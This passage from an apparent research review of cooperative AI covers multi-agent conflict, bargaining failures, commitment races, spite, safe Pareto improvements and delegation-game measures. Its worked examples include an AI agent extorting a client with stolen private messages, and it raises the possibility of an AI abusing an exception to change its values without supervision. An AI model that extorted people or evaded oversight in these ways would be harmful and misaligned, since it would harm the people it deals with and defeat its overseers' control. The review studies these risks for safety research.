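Coordination also does not require two willing parties. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) formally distinguishes coordinated intentions from cooperative ones. A single agent can carry out a coordinated intention by fitting its plan to what it knows of other agents' intentions, whereas a cooperative intention needs the active cooperation of everyone involved. A pedestrian weaving through a crowd is coordinating in this sense, and so is a pickpocket who knows where commuters will stand.

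Researchers also use "vertical" and "horizontal" in two different senses. Engineers in the tradition that Rauffet describes call cooperation vertical when one agent supervises another, and horizontal when agents share tasks and neither has authority. Dafoe and colleagues call a coordination problem vertical when one clear principal's wishes have priority, and horizontal when several principals' preferences count. Two warehouse robots of equal rank that serve the same owner are a horizontal pair in the engineers' sense but not in Dafoe and colleagues', because only the owner's preferences count.

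### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

| Agents' goals | Cooperation desirable | Cooperation undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Mixed | Conflict | Collusion |
| Opposed | Not applicable | Collusion |

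Miscoordination is a failure to reach a good outcome despite a clear, shared objective. Because the agents agree on what is best, an observer can measure how far short of it they fall. Two agents competing for the same prize don't share an objective in this sense, but team-mates who win or lose it together do. Even capable agents with a shared objective can fail to coordinate. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents of the time did much worse working together than a single agent did with the same total workload. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may pursue their own interests more effectively and do more damage.

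Collusion is cooperation that people don't want because it harms others, as when rival sellers keep prices high. What belongs in the right-hand column therefore depends on a judgement about whose interests count, since a cartel's members would call the same behaviour cooperation. The bottom entry in that column is odd because agents whose goals are completely opposed could gain nothing by colluding. Two chess players who fix a match and share a bribe must care about something besides the result, so their motives are mixed. The label makes sense if "opposed" refers to the goals that the organisers meant the players to have.

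In their report, Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier. They acknowledge that many people use the word more narrowly. In everyday speech, a conflict is a fight, in which the parties spend effort on harming or defeating each other. Wars and lawsuits are usually conflicts in both senses. If villagers empty a lake of fish because each takes a little too much, that is a conflict in the broad sense, even if nobody quarrels. If a strong party seizes a disputed field without a struggle or any damage, the dispossessed party has good reason to call it a conflict, but the outcome may lie on the frontier.

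The broad sense is useful because it covers losses that everyone had a reason to avoid, whether the cause was hostility, mistrust or haste. It is a separate question why parties so often miss bargains that would benefit them. The disadvantage of the broad sense is that it covers only waste, so it can't be used to judge whether an outcome is unjust.

Whether an outcome is a conflict also depends on which alternatives count as available. When both self-driving cars take the motorway, they get 3 each, which Sourbut and colleagues call a failure of cooperation. Yet none of the other three combinations of routes would be better for both cars, since if they separated, the car on the motorway would get 6 but the other only 2. The outcome is therefore on the frontier and is not a conflict. If the cars could toss a coin for the motorway and stick to the result, each would average (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and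 3 each would fall below the frontier, even though the cars had behaved in the same way. Calling an outcome a conflict therefore requires stating what the parties could have done, including whether they could have made a binding agreement.

### Hard cases

If two chess players care only about the score, their interests are completely opposed, yet their game never ends in conflict in the broad sense. A win usually scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the two scores always add up to 1. No result is better for both players than another, so every result is on the frontier and there is no joint loss to avoid. But if both players also want to get home, a draw after six hours is worse for both than a draw agreed after one hour.

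Extortion is harder to classify. Suppose an AI agent has obtained a client's private messages and demands 10 to keep them secret. Publishing them would cost the client 50 and, because of the legal risk, would cost the agent 5. If the client pays, the agent's payoff is 10 and the client's is −10. No available outcome is better for both, so the result is efficient when the threat succeeds without being carried out. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion under conflict, but their definition doesn't cover this case.

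They could reply that real extortion is rarely this efficient. Some victims refuse, and some blackmailers then publish, which gives −5 and −50 and is clearly off the frontier. Even a successful threat usually uses up resources. If the blackmailer spends 1 on breaking in and the client spends 1 on failed defences, the payoffs become 9 and −11, and both would have done better with the same payment and no break-in. But this reply accounts only for the waste, not for the 10 that changed hands, which is what the client would complain about.

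Defining cooperation as "improving joint welfare" requires a starting point from which to measure the improvement. In the same example, payment leaves the blackmailer 15 better off and the client 40 better off than publication would, so it looks like a joint gain if publication is the starting point. But the client is 10 worse off than if the blackmailer had left them alone. To exclude extortion, the starting point has to be the situation before the threat. The biological definition might count the payment as cooperation, since West and colleagues accept that punishment can enforce cooperation. Bratman's account excludes it, because a blackmailer has no commitment to supporting the client.

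The converse problem is unintended help. Norman describes a lorry that moves out of the middle lane as a car comes up behind it. The car's driver takes this for courtesy, but the lorry driver may not have seen the car and may only be heading for an exit. An observer can't tell which by watching. One way to find out is to ask whether the lorry would have changed lanes without the car there. If so, the benefit to the car didn't help cause the manoeuvre, and the same is true of the elephant and the beetle.

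That test is harder to apply to simple robots. Franklin's example is a group of machines that collect pucks. Each drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and turns another way. They seem to be working together, but no robot takes account of the others. Franklin was willing to call this cooperation without intention, and Norman was not. Both had a point. The benefit of working as a group doesn't explain any single turn a robot makes, but it may well explain why an engineer gave them all that rule. Other agents can influence what an agent does as it acts, or they can influence the process that shaped it. Doran listed deliberate design, learning during an agent's life and evolution as possible sources of such responsiveness.

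In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is the standard name for one of the two actions, but choosing it doesn't guarantee the outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. An assistant that books a single table while the other books several has chosen "cooperate" and receives a payoff of 0. If cooperation means an action, the assistant cooperated and the other exploited it, but if it means a joint achievement, the assistant only attempted to cooperate. Smith and colleagues count strategies, while Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare, so the same encounter could score differently in the two papers.

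The difficulty is greatest in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs already include everything the players care about and the players meet only once. An assistant that cooperates out of concern for the other's client is not playing this game, because that concern changes its payoffs. Even in this game, some decision theorists recommend cooperating with a very similar opponent, such as another copy of the same model. Their reasoning, as Hammond and colleagues describe it, is that the two will probably make the same choice, so if one cooperates, the other probably will too.

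With the restaurant payoffs, let q be the probability that the other assistant makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3q on average and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, that is, when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Those who accept this argument think cooperating is worth choosing because it is evidence that both assistants will cooperate. Critics judge an action only by its effects. They object that the other assistant's choice doesn't depend on this one, so a player should take the extra payoff that defecting brings in either case, however similar the two assistants are.

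### The distinctions that survive

Parties have a conflict of interest to the extent that their preferences are opposed, whether or not anyone acts on them. Preferences are fully opposed in chess and slightly opposed in the stag hunt. Conflict, in the broad sense, is an outcome that parties with mixed motives reach, and the term means little unless we specify which alternatives they had. Fighting is conduct that may or may not lead to that outcome. Extortion needs a separate term because it can wrong someone even when the outcome is efficient.

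It is most useful to define cooperation as conduct, that is, acting to improve the parties' joint welfare compared with their situation before any threat. Cooperation can fail, as it does when the other side defects, and parties can reach a good outcome without it, as the two maximin drivers do. Coordination means fitting actions together, which cooperation often requires but which rivals and pickpockets also do. A machine can cooperate or coordinate without having intentions of the kind Bratman describes. For its conduct to count as cooperation, though, the benefit to others must help explain what it does, which rules out the lorry on its way to the exit.

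An agent's reason for cooperating affects what it will do next. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may help a copy of itself because it cares about the group or because the copy happens to share its goals. Its behaviour looks the same in either case until the copy's rewards conflict with its own. An agent that cares about the group should then keep helping, while one that helped only because their goals matched should stop.

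To tell apart the motives behind cooperation, Perrault and Wilder put leading models in a simulated economy where each must pay 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shuts down for good if its balance falls below zero. In one round, a model with 9 credits chooses a package of paid tasks for itself and for another model that has 20. A model that gives up credits to help the other may be concerned for it or may hope for a favour in return, so researchers can vary whether the other model will learn of the choice. If generosity falls when the choice is secret, the hope of a return was part of the reason, provided that secrecy changes nothing else about how the model sees its partner. Perrault and Wilder found that similar-looking cooperation came from different mechanisms in different models, and that changing how the task was framed could alter a model's behaviour dramatically. A motive identified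 in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

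## Why agents fight when a bargain would serve them all

If both sides in a war or a lawsuit know that fighting will take lives, money or time, they could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states often fail to do this. He set aside explanations that rely on leaders being irrational or leaving the losses to soldiers and citizens, to see whether war could still occur without either.

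In his illustration, two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it, or they can fight at a cost of $20 each for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each party, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be the probability that party A wins, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs to A and B as fractions of the stake. Both prefer a deal to a fight whenever A's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The result requires that the parties don't enjoy gambling and can divide the stake finely enough.

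Both parties here expected to gain more from fighting than they would lose, since $30 is better than nothing. People often explain wars this way, but that expectation doesn't explain why the parties passed up a deal worth more. Fearon offers three possible answers: private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, an inability to make binding promises, and stakes that nobody can divide.

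*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies these answers to machines. It is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Clifton expects AI to change how well agents can make binding commitments, alter themselves or build successors, and predict one another. These changes could remove some causes of conflict and worsen others.

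### Private information and bluffing

Suppose the stake is still 100 and fighting still costs each side 20, but only A knows how strong it is. A wins with probability 0.5 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong, so fighting is worth 30 to a weak A and 60 to a strong one. B thinks there is a 0.6 probability that A is weak. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average payoff |
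|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A accepts and B keeps 70 | A fights and B gets 0 on average | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 0 = 42 |
| 60 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | 40 |

B does better by offering 30, even though this carries a 40 per cent risk of a fight that wastes 40. It would make the safer offer only if it thought A was less than 4/7 (about 57 per cent) likely to be weak. B has not miscalculated, but if A turns out to be strong, both would have done better with a deal that gave A 70 and B 30 than with the fight.

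A could tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same, because being believed would raise the offer it receives from 30 to 60. B therefore learns nothing from the claim. Fearon describes a similar failure in July 1914, when Russia warned that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but they can also make war more likely.

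Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia was almost certain that it could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. An AI agent with a secret way into a rival's network would have the same difficulty, because revealing it would let the rival block it.

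AI could weaken this cause of conflict if agents can inspect each other, for instance by reading each other's code. If B could verify A's strength, it would offer 30 to a weak A and 60 to a strong one, and they would never fight. B's average payoff would rise from 42 to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58, a gain equal to the average waste of 16 that inspection prevents.

But A might not agree to an inspection. In this example, a strong A gains nothing from proving its strength, because B never offers more than the 60 that fighting is worth to A. B would have to share some of the savings to give it a reason to agree. A weak A could end up worse off. If B thought A was equally likely to be weak or strong, it would offer 60 to be safe, and an inspection would lower a weak A's offer by 30.

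The two sides must still agree on what the information they have shared implies about their chances of winning. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. Clifton is less sure that real agents would, and suggests they might need a third party whom both trust to estimate the odds. Clifton also notes that AI systems lack signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger.

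### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if one of them could not be held to a deal. Fearon's main example is preventive war, which simple numbers can illustrate. A and B will divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year.

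Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to B. If B waits, A will be able to take everything next year, because a war would then be worth −10 to B. Even if A gives B all of this year's 100, B gets less than it would by attacking now. A deal that gave B 130 of the 200 would be better for both, since the war is worth only 40 to A. But A would have to leave B at least 30 next year, when nothing would force it to. In this account, B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

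A large advantage for whoever strikes first can have a similar effect. Suppose the attacker wins with probability 0.75. Each side then needs at least 75 − 20 = 55 to accept peace, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, because the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make war more likely by narrowing the range of workable deals.

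Rapid progress in AI could shift power between states in this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two main causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The commitment problem may be easier to solve when the parties are AI agents. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* says that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. In the example above, A could let another program, whose instructions B can check, decide next year's division. B would then have no reason to attack, provided A could not overrule the program once A had grown stronger.

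Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations, because parties can usually add payments, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Drawing lots can settle who gets an indivisible prize only if the loser won't fight for it afterwards.

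Clifton adapts an example from Powell in which two countries trust the same war simulator. They run it once, and the winner takes the whole territory. If the territory is worth 100 and each country has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 from the simulation, compared with 30 from a real war. AI might produce better simulators, but they would not help if the loser refused to accept the result.

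### Rival standards of fairness

In Fearon's first example, any split that gives each side between 31 and 69 dollars would work, and an equal division is the obvious choice. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with no such obvious answer. In one, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Their payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

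Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky gives more to the player who does worse. Tossing a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another well-known standard. All three standards are impartial, in the sense that swapping the players' names would not change the result. Two agents could therefore both try to be fair but go to different concerts because they use different standards.

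Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the concert game and an unequal coin-collecting game, they did slightly worse even when both had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In the coin game, some agents mistook their partner's standard for cheating and punished it.

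Agents did better when they had a list of acceptable standards and could switch when they noticed their partner following a different one. They then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. But a partner that insists on one standard can exploit an agent that accepts several, because the flexible agent will end up following the partner's standard. A developer who expects other agents to be flexible therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one.

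These were small games in which each agent knew the other's rewards, so they don't show how common such failures would be elsewhere. Still, separate training could make this cause of conflict worse, because companies may build different standards into their agents before the agents meet. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use. That might settle some disagreements, though each agent would still gain by arguing for the principle that favours it.

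### Commitments made too early

The ability to make binding promises can avert a preventive war, but it also lets agents bind themselves to threats. In the game of chicken, each driver has a reason to bind himself first, for instance by visibly throwing out his steering wheel. Clifton warns that AI systems or their overseers could enter such a "commitment race" by hurrying to lock in threats and demands.

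In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If it takes time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible. But an agent that is known to back down invites higher demands, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally.

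Agents can also clash even when they can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants that must agree on a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, neither principal gets anything. Suppose each side expects the other's program to give way to one that always insists on its own favourite slot. Both sides then submit programs that always insist. The meeting never happens, even though the programs can read each other, because each side chose its program based on a mistaken belief about the other's.

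Clifton therefore doubts that transparency always helps. Close monitoring might reveal a rival's dangerous commitment before it is complete, but it can also encourage such commitments, because throwing out a steering wheel is less useful if nobody can see it. Clifton suggests a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a stated split. This depends on both sides working out the split in the same way, so it can fail for the same reason as the concert game.

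Machines would probably make this cause of conflict worse, because they may be able to commit faster and more firmly than people. But waiting to commit can also rule out a bargain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For example, two neighbours can agree to insure each other against fire only while neither knows whose house will burn.

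### Spite

The parties discussed so far care only about their own results or their principals'. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group. An agent that punishes cheating only to deter it is not spiteful.

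Spite makes fighting more attractive by turning the other side's losses into a benefit. Go back to Fearon's $100, and suppose each party feels every dollar the other receives as a loss of 50 cents. If x is A's share, A prefers the deal when

x − 0.5(100 − x) > 30 − 0.5 × 30,

that is, when x is above about $43. Without spite, $30 was enough. The same applies to B, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks from $40 wide to about $13. If each felt the other's dollar as a full dollar lost, the dispute would be zero-sum and no deal would be better for both than fighting. A narrower range also leaves less room for mistakes about the other side's strength.

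Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite. Training may reward spite because a reputation for it can frighten others into giving way. If developers select agents by rank, as some tournaments did, an agent can also gain directly by harming its rivals. An agent may copy vengeful behaviour from people. Finally, an agent that learns to punish cheats may carry the habit into situations where it deters nobody.

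Developers could try to reduce spite by selecting agents for their absolute scores instead of their rank, using fewer zero-sum games in training and filtering out examples of pointless revenge. But a useful agent must sometimes punish or refuse, and its behaviour may not reveal whether it does so out of spite. Other agents might also offer worse deals to an agent they know is less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know how spiteful it is or may already have settled on their own strategies. The researchers are not confident that developers can reliably reduce spite in a system whose goals have already gone wrong.

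### Safe Pareto improvements

Even parties that can make any joint promise may fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. In the game of chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve. Neither will then agree to toss a coin for who goes straight, because each thinks he would do better without the toss. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, because each does best by insisting that he will go straight.

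A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), people who send representatives to play a game for them jointly change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is guaranteed at least as much as before. Simulated war can be another example. The parties make the same demands as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they honour the result of a simulation instead of fighting.

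Another version, which Clifton calls a surrogate goal, limits the damage from threats. In one example, if the target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Now suppose the target uses an AI representative that gives equal weight to an extra goal, which the target doesn't value. The threatener would lose only 1.9 by attacking this goal, so it threatens the extra goal instead. The representative is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, the target loses nothing.

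Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct an improvement for a version of chicken.

| Players' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

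Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players would play both games the same way. Neither player does worse than in the old game, whatever they choose.

The extra value comes from an option that the second player would never normally take, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The players agree on what each pair of choices will stand for, then carry that out. If the first chooses "straight" and the second "swerve", the second takes the unattractive option and the first pays it 3. If both choose "straight", a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements much more common. If the players can also make contracts with an outsider, improvements exist in almost every game whose payoffs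 don't always add up to the same total.

A party may not agree to a deal even when everyone would gain from it. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied programs that bargain as usual but renegotiate if they fail to agree. For example, the two scheduling assistants could each insist on their favourite slot, then fall back on the third if neither gives way. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each side prefers a program that does this. Each can then count on at least the lowest payoff it would get from any efficient outcome. For each assistant, that is 1 instead of 0, which is no more than it would get by giving in completely. The method limits the damage from a failed negotiation but doesn't make the deal fair.

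Making failed bargaining less harmful can also encourage tougher demands, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to agree to such an arrangement only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to ask for more. According to a 2026 post summarised in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a party may also refuse in order to signal aggressiveness, or the parties may insist on different improvements. The guarantee for renegotiating programs also assumes that each side can verify the other's program and that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate, but agents that could meet these conditions would already have solved much of the problem of trust.

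### Would capable agents bargain well anyway?

Fighting is wasteful, so very capable agents have a reason to avoid it. DiGiovanni thinks that any AI powerful enough to start a catastrophic conflict would probably also be clever enough to use a safe Pareto improvement, but that people can't rely on this because hasty decisions by early AI systems or their developers could rule out such improvements first.

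For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. Developers have reason to hesitate, since an AI with other motives might abuse the exception to change its values unsupervised.

In the worked example, B calculates correctly and still accepts a 40 per cent risk of a fight. More intelligence would not change its offer, but better information about A would. Greater capability should prevent conflicts caused by reasoning errors, and it may help agents verify claims and keep promises. It is less likely to prevent conflicts in which each side gains on average by taking a risk or by committing first.

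Clifton adds that the agents may not bargain rationally, because people may direct their negotiations and some training methods could instil human-like bargaining habits. In DiGiovanni's informal experience, most language models available in early 2026 reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. Newer models may do better. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safer alternatives.

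## Serving one person and getting along with others

An AI agent that acts for someone can fail by misunderstanding what that person wants or by failing to cooperate with others. A lawyer can fail in the same ways, by negotiating excellent terms on a house the client never wanted or by losing the right house because talks with the seller break down. A booking assistant that reserves a steakhouse for a vegetarian has what Dafoe and colleagues call a vertical problem, because one principal's wishes have priority. Two assistants that hoard tables for rival clients have a horizontal problem, because both clients' wishes count.

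Dafoe and colleagues put alignment largely outside cooperative AI. Alignment research tries to give a machine the preferences its principal intends, whereas cooperative AI takes everyone's basic preferences as given and looks for better joint results. If alignment succeeds, the principal and the machine have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues regard as an edge case among cooperation problems. If it falls short, researchers look for methods of control that let the principal's wishes prevail anyway, which are also not a focus of cooperative AI. According to Dafoe and colleagues, research on alignment and control pays relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

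This is a sensible way to divide the research, but some remedies belong to both parts. Making an agent less spiteful or giving it a surrogate goal, as the previous section described, changes its preferences in order to improve its dealings with others.

### One or many on each side

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction. It distinguishes four cases, based on whether one or several people delegate a task and whether one or several AI systems receive it.

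| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or body | A client with a booking assistant | A warehouse owner with a fleet of robots |
| Several people or bodies | A clinic's patients, with one agent that schedules them all | Restaurant clients, each with an assistant |

An institution counts as one person here if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open how united it must be. A company whose directors are feuding might be better described as several principals.

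Dafoe and colleagues' distinction depends only on the number of principals, so it misses the difference, shown in the table, between coordinating actions and settling conflicting wishes. The warehouse robots have to coordinate even though there are no conflicting wishes to settle, while the clinic's agent has to decide whose appointment to move even though there is no other agent involved.

Critch and Krueger organise their agenda around delegation because the meaning of "alignment" is fairly clear only when one system serves one person. It is much less clear when the system serves several people who disagree. With several systems, "alignment" could mean that each one serves its own principal or that their combined behaviour serves everybody. The restaurant assistants each serve their own client faithfully, but together they serve neither client well.

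People who share one system have to settle their disagreements through it. Critch and Krueger suggest research on systems that find plans everyone can accept, even when they can't agree on the facts. They also discuss who should be able to shut a shared system down. If a shutdown requires every overseer's consent, one of them can keep a faulty system running, but if any overseer can stop it alone, a malicious one can use the threat of a shutdown as leverage.

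Critch and Krueger expect that success with one person and one powerful system would soon lead to more complicated cases. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators could also sell copies, and other research groups would try to reproduce it. A breakthrough in alignment could then do harm by prompting companies to release many systems that each serve their own user well but were not designed to deal with one another. Critch and Krueger still regard alignment as the first prerequisite, and they expect research on it to help with the harder cases. They worry about releasing the results before research on those cases has caught up.

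People might cope with this without special preparation. Critch and Krueger point out that governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' automated trading systems sent the stock market into a sudden fall. They argue that it is wise to prepare for the worse outcome, though they don't predict which precedent AI will follow.

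### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues use mathematics to study the case of many people and many systems. In their delegation games, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. The two sets differ if an agent has learned its principal's wishes badly or has goals of its own.

The third section used the cars' payoffs from the road example. The full example also includes the passengers, whose goals differ slightly from those of their cars.

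| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, seafront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Seafront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Seafront, seafront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up. The outcome of 3 each is below the Pareto frontier only if the cars can take turns or draw lots (see the third section).

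Judged by the cars' payoffs, this is a horizontal problem, because both payoffs favour the same road. But the first passenger likes the sea view, and both passengers get their best result when the first car takes the seafront and the second takes the motorway. A car that served the first passenger faithfully would never do worse by taking the seafront, and the passengers would then average 5, compared with 2.5 when both cars take the motorway. The congestion therefore results from a vertical problem in the first car.

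Better cooperation between the cars might not solve it. The cars' payoffs add up to 8 whichever car takes the seafront, so two cars that cooperated perfectly, judged by their own payoffs, could send the second car there. The passengers would then average only 3.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues separate what agents want from how well they pursue it, both individually and as a group. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

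Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Because rescaling an agent's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, the payoffs first need a standard form. Let uᵢ be the list of agent i's payoffs for every outcome, and let cᵢ be a central value, such as the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Let m be a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, and let mᵢ = m(uᵢ − cᵢ). The standardised payoffs are vᵢ = (uᵢ − cᵢ)/mᵢ. With a hat marking the same quantities for the principal, individual alignment is

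IAᵢ = 1 − ½ m(v̂ᵢ − vᵢ).

Alignment equals 1 when agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. To keep the arithmetic easy, Sourbut and colleagues measure the size of a list in this example by its largest entry, ignoring minus signs. In the order of the table, the first car's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference between the two lists is 4/3, so the first car's alignment is 1 − (4/3)/2 = 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6.

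Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to its best reply. Given what the others do, let b be the best payoff agent i could get, a the worst, and x the payoff it does get. Then

ICᵢ = (x − a)/(b − a).

If the second car is on the motorway, the first gets a payoff of 3 for taking the motorway too, or 2 for taking the seafront. If it took the motorway nine times in ten, it would average 2.9 and score 0.9. Because the measure uses the agent's own payoffs, the first car scores a perfect 1 for always taking the motorway, even though its passenger doesn't want that road.

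Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff. The imaginary agent's standardised payoffs are μ = Σᵢ(uᵢ − cᵢ)/Σᵢmᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all the agents. Then

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ) · m(μ − vᵢ).

The fraction mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ gives more weight to agents with more at stake. The two cars score 1/3 and their passengers score 5/8, so the cars disagree more than the people they carry.

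Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy, a standard measure of what a group loses when everyone acts selfishly. Game theorists usually express it as a ratio, dividing the best achievable total by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. It is 4/3 for the two cars and 3 for the restaurant assistants. Sourbut and colleagues instead ask how much of the gap between the two the agents manage to close. If w is the average payoff the agents get, then

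w ≥ w′ + CC · (w⋆ − w₀),

where w⋆ is the highest average they could achieve and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. The remaining term, w′, is the worst average that could result if each agent fell short of its best reply by as much as its individual capability implies. For agents that make no such mistakes, w′ equals w₀. Two cars that always meet on the motorway have a collective capability of 0, and two that always split up have a capability of 1. If they split up half the time, they average 3.5 and score 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether the cars manage this through promises, reputation or traffic rules.

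Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. A high alignment score is therefore no evidence that agents can work together.

### How much the principals can lose

The main result puts an upper limit on what the principals lose. If ŵ is the average payoff they get and ŵ⋆ is the highest average they could have had, then

ŵ⋆ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w′) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

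Here n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of m and equals 1 in the road example. The number r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' and lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ. R corrects for agents whose payoffs give their principals the wrong relative weights.

The principals' loss is at most the sum of four amounts, which reflect how far the agents' goals differ from their principals', how many mistakes the agents make individually, how badly they work together and how unevenly they weigh their principals' interests. For the two cars, with r set to 1, these amounts are 7/3, 0, 1 and 1/3. Their sum, about 3.7, is an upper limit on the loss rather than an estimate of it, and the passengers actually lose 2.5.

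A separate limit applies to losses that come from the clash of interests itself. If w₊ is the average the agents would get if each could have its own favourite outcome, then

w₊ − w⋆ ≤ (K/n)(1 − CA) Σᵢmᵢ.

For the two cars, the right-hand side is ½ × 2/3 × 6 = 2. This equals the drop from the ideal average of 6 to the achievable 4, so the limit is tight in this case.

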